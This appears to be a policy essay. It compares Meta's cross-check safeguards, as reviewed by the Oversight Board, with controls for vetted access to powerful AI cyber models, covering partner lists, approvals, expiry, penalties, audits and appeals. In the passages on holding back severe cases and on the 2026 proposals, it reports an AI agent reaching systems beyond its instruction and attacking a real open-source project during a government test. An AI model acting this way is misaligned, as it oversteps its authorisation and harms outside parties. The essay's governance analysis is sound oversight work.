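Published criteria and open applications can work for AI access without changes. They are most needed for the federal list, and OpenAI could make its criteria detailed enough for a rejected company to tell which ones it didn't meet.

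### Naming the partners

The Oversight Board also wanted Meta to mark some listed accounts publicly, including those of officials, political candidates, media organisations and business partners. Human rights defenders and others at risk would stay unmarked unless they opted in. Meta refused, arguing that a mark would attract hijackers and false reports, and that people would exploit the system to spread harmful posts.

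The Board had expected these objections. It replied that Meta could protect marked accounts better, as it already did for some journalists, and that many users assumed famous accounts were on the lists anyway.

The AI cases mostly support the Board, although the evidence is thin. Anthropic named 11 Glasswing partners, and the one known leak of Mythos Preview came through a contractor's environment. There is no sign that publishing the names contributed to the leak, but a partner that attackers chose from the list might not say so publicly.

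Naming a partner adds the most risk when the partner is obscure. Most attackers would expect Microsoft to have early access to a powerful model. They would learn more from the name of a six-person company that writes software for water utilities, since it may be an easy way to reach the same model. AI programmes could therefore adopt the Board's distinction with a small change. They would name large companies and public bodies, let smaller partners choose whether to be named, and publish the number of unnamed partners by country, size and industry. Those counts would be enough to reveal a bias like the one towards the United States and Canada in Meta's lists.

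Open application also solves a problem that Meta did not, because a company that applies for AI access knows its own status and, in OpenAI's programme, signs additional terms. The Board asked Meta to tell account holders they were listed, let them decline and have them commit again to the rules. Meta was still considering the option to decline, and it refused to require the extra commitment, partly because doing so might confuse people about who had to follow the rules.

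### Keeping sales and lobbying out of the decision

The Board wanted specialists to decide who went on the lists, free of political and economic influence. Staff who dealt with governments could nominate accounts but not approve them, because they also lobbied the officials they might be listing.

Meta accepted this in part. Its operations staff assessed three of the six categories of accounts, while its legal and partnerships teams assessed the other three, so some of the people responsible for keeping partners happy helped decide who got special treatment. Meta argued that these teams had specialised knowledge and that economic considerations inevitably play some part in a business. In late 2025 it began having separate specialists recheck the list of government and civic accounts, which its policy and social impact staff had typically chosen.

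AI companies have the same conflict. In April 2026 OpenAI managed companies' access to its verified programme through its sales channels, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT 5.4 Cyber*. The application form also had a section on the applicant's relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI may have an innocent reason for asking, such as matching the application to an existing account. But applicants cannot know whether being a good customer helps unless OpenAI hides their answers from whoever decides.

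The safeguard needs some adjustment because sales staff often have useful information about customers. An account manager may know that a customer has no security team, whatever its application says. The company could let sales staff submit such facts in writing and keep them on file, while hiding the customer's spending from the people who decide on access. It should also not pay anyone a commission when a customer gets access.

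Officials who negotiate contracts with the companies or manage the administration's political relations with them should have no role in the federal list. Anthropic's dispute with the defence department shows why this matters, since a company should not lose early access for its defenders because it refused a contract term.

### A second approver

A single employee could add an account to a list, so the Board wanted at least two people from different teams to approve each addition. It also wanted to exclude anyone with a personal or business relationship with the account holder from the decision.

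Meta classed its answer as "implementing in part" but rejected the main idea. It said a second approver would take staff from urgent work and that it sometimes had to add accounts quickly during a crisis. It offered training, yearly audits and quality checks instead. At the end of 2025, it had still not decided which teams should review the lists.

Meta could have met the fair concern about speed by adding an account immediately and letting the protection lapse unless a second person confirmed it within, say, three days. Staff time was a better reason for Meta to skip a second opinion than it would be for an AI company. If a second opinion takes ten minutes, checking 660,000 accounts once would take 110,000 hours, or about a year's work for 60 people. Checking 2,000 organisations would take one person about two months. Even at two hours each, it would take two people only a little more than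 a year.

The US government acts as a second approver in some decisions about AI access. It helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier, and the executive order has developers and officials choose trusted partners together. A second approver can restrain a company that wants to reward its customers, and the company can object if officials want to reward their friends. This safeguard works only if each side makes its own assessment and can refuse. If officials simply approve names from a developer's customer list, the developer is effectively deciding alone.

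The safeguard can carry over unchanged for organisations seeking the more powerful tiers, but it would be excessive to apply it to the thousands of individuals who pass an identity check to get slightly fewer refusals.

### Expiry dates and re-checks

The Board asked Meta to review every listed account at least once a year. Meta already did this for most accounts, but it reviewed a small group of former officials and other civic figures only every three years because their prominence changed little. Meta agreed to remove some accounts sooner, such as those of athletes it had added for the Tokyo Olympics.

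Meta made the most progress on this safeguard. By the end of 2025, software was submitting many accounts for re-evaluation before their status expired, and Meta marked the recommendation complete.

A one-year approval can be too long for AI access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a British government assessment that AI models' cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, a partner approved in January would be using models eight times as capable by the following January. Even if the partner remained trustworthy, its security and supervision could have become inadequate. The UK AI Security Institute had this problem when it kept allowing internet access in its tests after the models had become much more dangerous.

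A partner's status should expire on a fixed date or when a new model passes a danger threshold, whichever comes first. OpenAI does part of this by requiring separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. To limit the burden, partners whose staff, ownership and security have not changed could renew by confirming a few facts, and a random sample of them would get a full review.

The expiry also has to work in practice. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend login credentials that expire automatically, searches for dormant accounts and a checklist for ending access. Their report, for the British defence think tank RUSI, covers outside evaluators, but the same steps would suit any partner. Facebook's 90-day rule failed for two years without anyone noticing, which suggests also testing whether the cut-off works.

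### Removal after violations

The Board proposed that listed accounts lose their protection after a set number of violations, perhaps three, though they could remain on Facebook. Meta would warn account holders as violations added up, and they could appeal and later reapply.

Meta initially refused to remove accounts for the number of violations alone, but it has since moved closer to the Board's position. For accounts it had listed because of past wrongful penalties, it introduced software that finds frequent offenders and sends them for immediate review instead of leaving them until the next annual check. Reviewers still decide whether to remove them.

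AI companies have the power to remove partners but have published few rules for using it. The Comcast authors' essay for Aspen Digital calls for misuse thresholds and consequences that everyone knows in advance. Three strikes would be a poor threshold for AI access, because one deliberate attack on a hospital is worse than dozens of careless requests. The penalty should depend on severity:

- An unauthorised attack would bring immediate suspension.
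- Work outside the approved purpose would bring a warning, and suspension if the partner repeated it.
- A failure to report a change of staff or ownership would bring a short deadline to correct it.

A mistaken suspension could also do harm, especially if it cut off a company during a cyberattack. The provider could usually move the partner to the public version of the model during an investigation instead of closing the account. Regulators similarly suspend a trusted flagger's status while they investigate, but the flagger can still send ordinary reports. The provider should also adopt the rule from Facebook's 2019 settlement that penalties must not depend on how much a customer spends.

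### Holding back the most severe cases

The Board asked Meta to hide or remove posts that seemed to be severe violations while the posts awaited extra review. For posts that seemed less serious, it suggested milder measures, such as slowing their spread. Meta accepted the recommendation in full and said it already did both to some extent.

An AI provider has to apply this safeguard before the model answers. Anthropic does this for the worst uses by keeping some bans in force for every tier. For requests that are dangerous but possibly legitimate, a provider could hold the answer until a person has reviewed it. If partners made a million requests a day, software flagged one in 10,000 and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 25 hours a day, which four people could handle.

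Waiting for review could hurt a company that is under attack. To limit delays, partners could register the systems they are allowed to test, and the provider would hold only requests that seem to involve other systems. While a request is on hold, the provider could still offer partial help, such as describing a flaw and suggesting a repair without writing an attack.

AI agents' actions need the same control, since an agent given a harmless instruction can end up accessing systems it should not. Blocking connections to unregistered systems would have prevented Mythos 5 from attacking a real open-source project during the British test.

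### Error and misuse rates by tier

The Board wanted Meta to publish how often cross-check prevented mistakes, how long decisions took, and how often Meta wrongly removed posts or wrongly left them up. It also wanted breakdowns by account type, country and language. Meta agreed to publish an annual report but would not commit to particular figures. By the end of 2025 it could calculate some of those figures but had not published them.

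AI programmes need basic figures for each tier on the share of legitimate requests the model refuses and the number of serious violations by partners. The programmes should also show whether large and small partners face the same penalties.

The table below is an invented yearly report for a company with two tiers. A partner counts as large if it spends more than $1 million a year with the company, because spending is an obvious source of leverage.

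| Group | Partners | Requests | Legitimate requests wrongly refused | Serious violations | Partners responsible | Partners removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier, small | 360 | 2 million | 4% | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Lower tier, large | 20 | 3 million | 4% | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Upper tier, small | 40 | 1 million | 1% | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Upper tier, large | 20 | 4 million | 1% | 60 | 12 | 1 |
| All small partners | 400 | 3 million | 3% | 40 | 32 | 16 |
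| All large partners | 40 | 7 million | 2.3% | 80 | 20 | 2 |

Looser safeguards seem worthwhile on these figures. For every million legitimate requests, the upper tier wrongly refuses 30,000 fewer than the lower tier. It has 14 serious violations per million requests, compared with 10 in the lower tier. The benefit of looser safeguards therefore outweighs the added harm unless one violation does as much harm as 7,500 wrongful refusals. The added harm could still outweigh the benefit if upper-tier violations were far more damaging than lower-tier ones.

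The penalties are more worrying. The company removed 40 small partners for every 100 violations by small partners, but only 2.5 large partners for every 100 violations by large ones. If it published only the share of partners it removed, it would appear slightly stricter with large partners, since it removed 5% of them and 4% of small ones.

This sixteenfold gap exaggerates the problem. A company can remove a partner only once, and large offenders averaged four violations each, compared with 1.25 for small ones. A fairer measure is the share of offenders that lost access, which was 50% for small partners and 10% for large ones. If size made no difference, about seven of the 18 partners removed would have been large, but only two were. Chance alone would produce a gap this favourable to large partners only about three times in 1,000.

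A large partner may still have kept its access for an innocent reason. If one of a bank's 500 approved users breaks the rules and the bank dismisses him, removing the whole bank would punish 499 people who did nothing wrong. The report should also state how often individual users lost access, and compare similar cases, such as every partner's first unauthorised attack. If small firms lost access within a day and large ones within a month, the number of employees would not explain the difference.

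The company could also make its record look better than it was. It might classify a large customer's violation as a misunderstanding, so someone outside the company should judge a sample of cases again. Customers with data-retention exemptions would appear unusually well behaved if the company couldn't inspect their requests. The report should therefore give the share of each group's traffic that the company could check.

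Some figures may be too revealing to publish. With only 20 large partners in the upper tier, competitors might guess which one the company had removed. The company could publish the combined figures and give the full table to an auditor.

### Outside audit

The Oversight Board wrote that internal audits of cross-check would not be enough without outside oversight. It suggested that the Board, researchers or civil society groups could audit the program using anonymised data, but it did not include an external audit in its 32 recommendations. The closest recommendation was to give outside researchers a way to obtain unpublished data. Meta accepted this in full, though at first it promised only to evaluate possible solutions.

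An auditor could check an AI programme more thoroughly than anyone could check Meta's cross-check programme, provided the AI provider kept its logs. The auditor would need the list of partners, the approval files, each partner's spending and a sample of requests. Some requests would describe unfixed flaws, so the auditor should read the sample on the provider's systems and take no copies. The auditor could also repeat the reporter's experiment with Meta's advertising agencies by trying to rent access from an approved partner.

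*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a certification scheme that could be a model for auditing access lists. The paper examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care to find ways to make AI developers protect their systems. In its industry-led option, an independent assessor audits a company, a committee reviews the result and a public registry lists the companies that pass. Companies that fall short can lose their certificates. Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect only medium-low compliance because joining is voluntary. An audit of access lists would have the same weakness unless governments or large customers required it.

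A company that can replace a critical auditor has too much influence over the result. To prevent this, Facebook's 2019 settlement required the government to approve the assessor, but the public received a heavily redacted report. An AI auditor should at least publish its conclusions and say whether the company withheld anything the auditor needed.

### Appeal

In 2023 Meta partly accepted a recommendation to let users appeal more decisions within the company, and fully accepted another to let them appeal all eligible decisions to the Board. It planned to start with users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and India.

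An appeal about AI access may concern a rejected application, a refused request or the loss of a partner's status. Appeals over refused requests usually need a quick decision, because someone dealing with an attack cannot wait two weeks. A company that loses its status needs the reasons, a chance to respond and a reviewer who did not make the original decision. Anthropic's option to reapply does not replace these protections.

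AI companies could tell applicants whether the problem was their identity, ownership, security or conduct. Even this limited explanation would help honest applicants correct mistakes, such as those OpenAI made when it wrongly disrupted some users' access. Companies can reasonably object that more detailed reasons would teach attackers how to avoid detection.

### What the 2026 proposals add

"Responsible Advanced Access", a proposal by authors at Comcast, draws a comparison with the rules for reporting software flaws. Those rules developed from the late 1980s, when researchers sometimes published flaws immediately and companies sometimes treated the researchers as attackers. They gave companies time to fix flaws and protected researchers acting in good faith. The proposal calls for similar rules for AI access, with public eligibility criteria, a transparent application process and a phased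 release.

Software vulnerability disclosure shows that a process can be public while sensitive details stay secret. It is less helpful on how to choose partners, because someone who finds a flaw in a company's software usually reports it to that company, while an AI provider has to choose among thousands of plausible defenders.

Aspen Digital's biographies of the authors point to a possible conflict of interest. The essay suggests existing bodies that could coordinate access, including a government advisory committee called NSTAC and the councils that represent critical industries. One author has led an NSTAC working group, and two help run committees of the communications industry's council. They probably understand the problem well. But if established companies wrote the criteria through such bodies, they could favour themselves without anyone acting dishonestly. Small firms, open-source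 maintainers and public-interest groups would need seats too.

Hurel and colleagues are more specific about security. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they match different kinds of access with risks such as theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. They recommend logging evaluators' sessions, using physical security keys, assessing an evaluator's security before granting access and providing legal protection for good-faith research.

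Google supported the project, and staff from leading AI companies took part in the workshops. This may have led the report to focus more on protecting the companies' models, though it also argues that evaluators need enough access to do their work. Its scope is a more important limit, because it covers independent evaluators of closed models and leaves out government bodies and ordinary security customers. None of its seven risk categories covers a model attacking outsiders on its own initiative, which happened in the British government's test two months after publication, so its controls would need to cover the model's behaviour as well as the evaluator's.

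### The cost to small applicants

Strict requirements can turn a fair list into one that only large companies can join. One European trusted flagger spent more than 200 hours on its application. A five-person security firm that spent 200 hours applying to each of three AI providers would use 600 of its roughly 9,000 working hours a year, or nearly 7%. For a company with 5,000 employees, 600 hours would be less than 0.01% of the year's working hours. The smaller firm would also have to pay for security equipment and outside assessments, and repeat some of the work at each renewal.

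Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity. A small firm that only scans its own code should not need the same controls as one that writes exploits. But a firm that writes exploits can cause as much harm with five employees as with 5,000, so the provider should not relax the important controls because the firm is small. The provider could offer a secure environment that the firm uses remotely, which would be cheaper than having the firm build its own.

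A shared certificate would also help. A firm would prove its identity, competence and security once, and every provider would accept the result. But a fraudster who fooled one assessor could then get access from every provider. Providers should therefore tell each other promptly when they suspend a partner, and still decide for themselves who can use the most powerful models.

Some applicants would still need money. The Comcast paper acknowledges that finding flaws faster raises the immediate cost of fixing them, and suggests that public funding may be necessary. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a budget that pays for 1,000 scans with a small model would pay for about 40 with Mythos. They want the government to negotiate access to cheaper models too, which might help a rural hospital more than a place on the most exclusive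 list.
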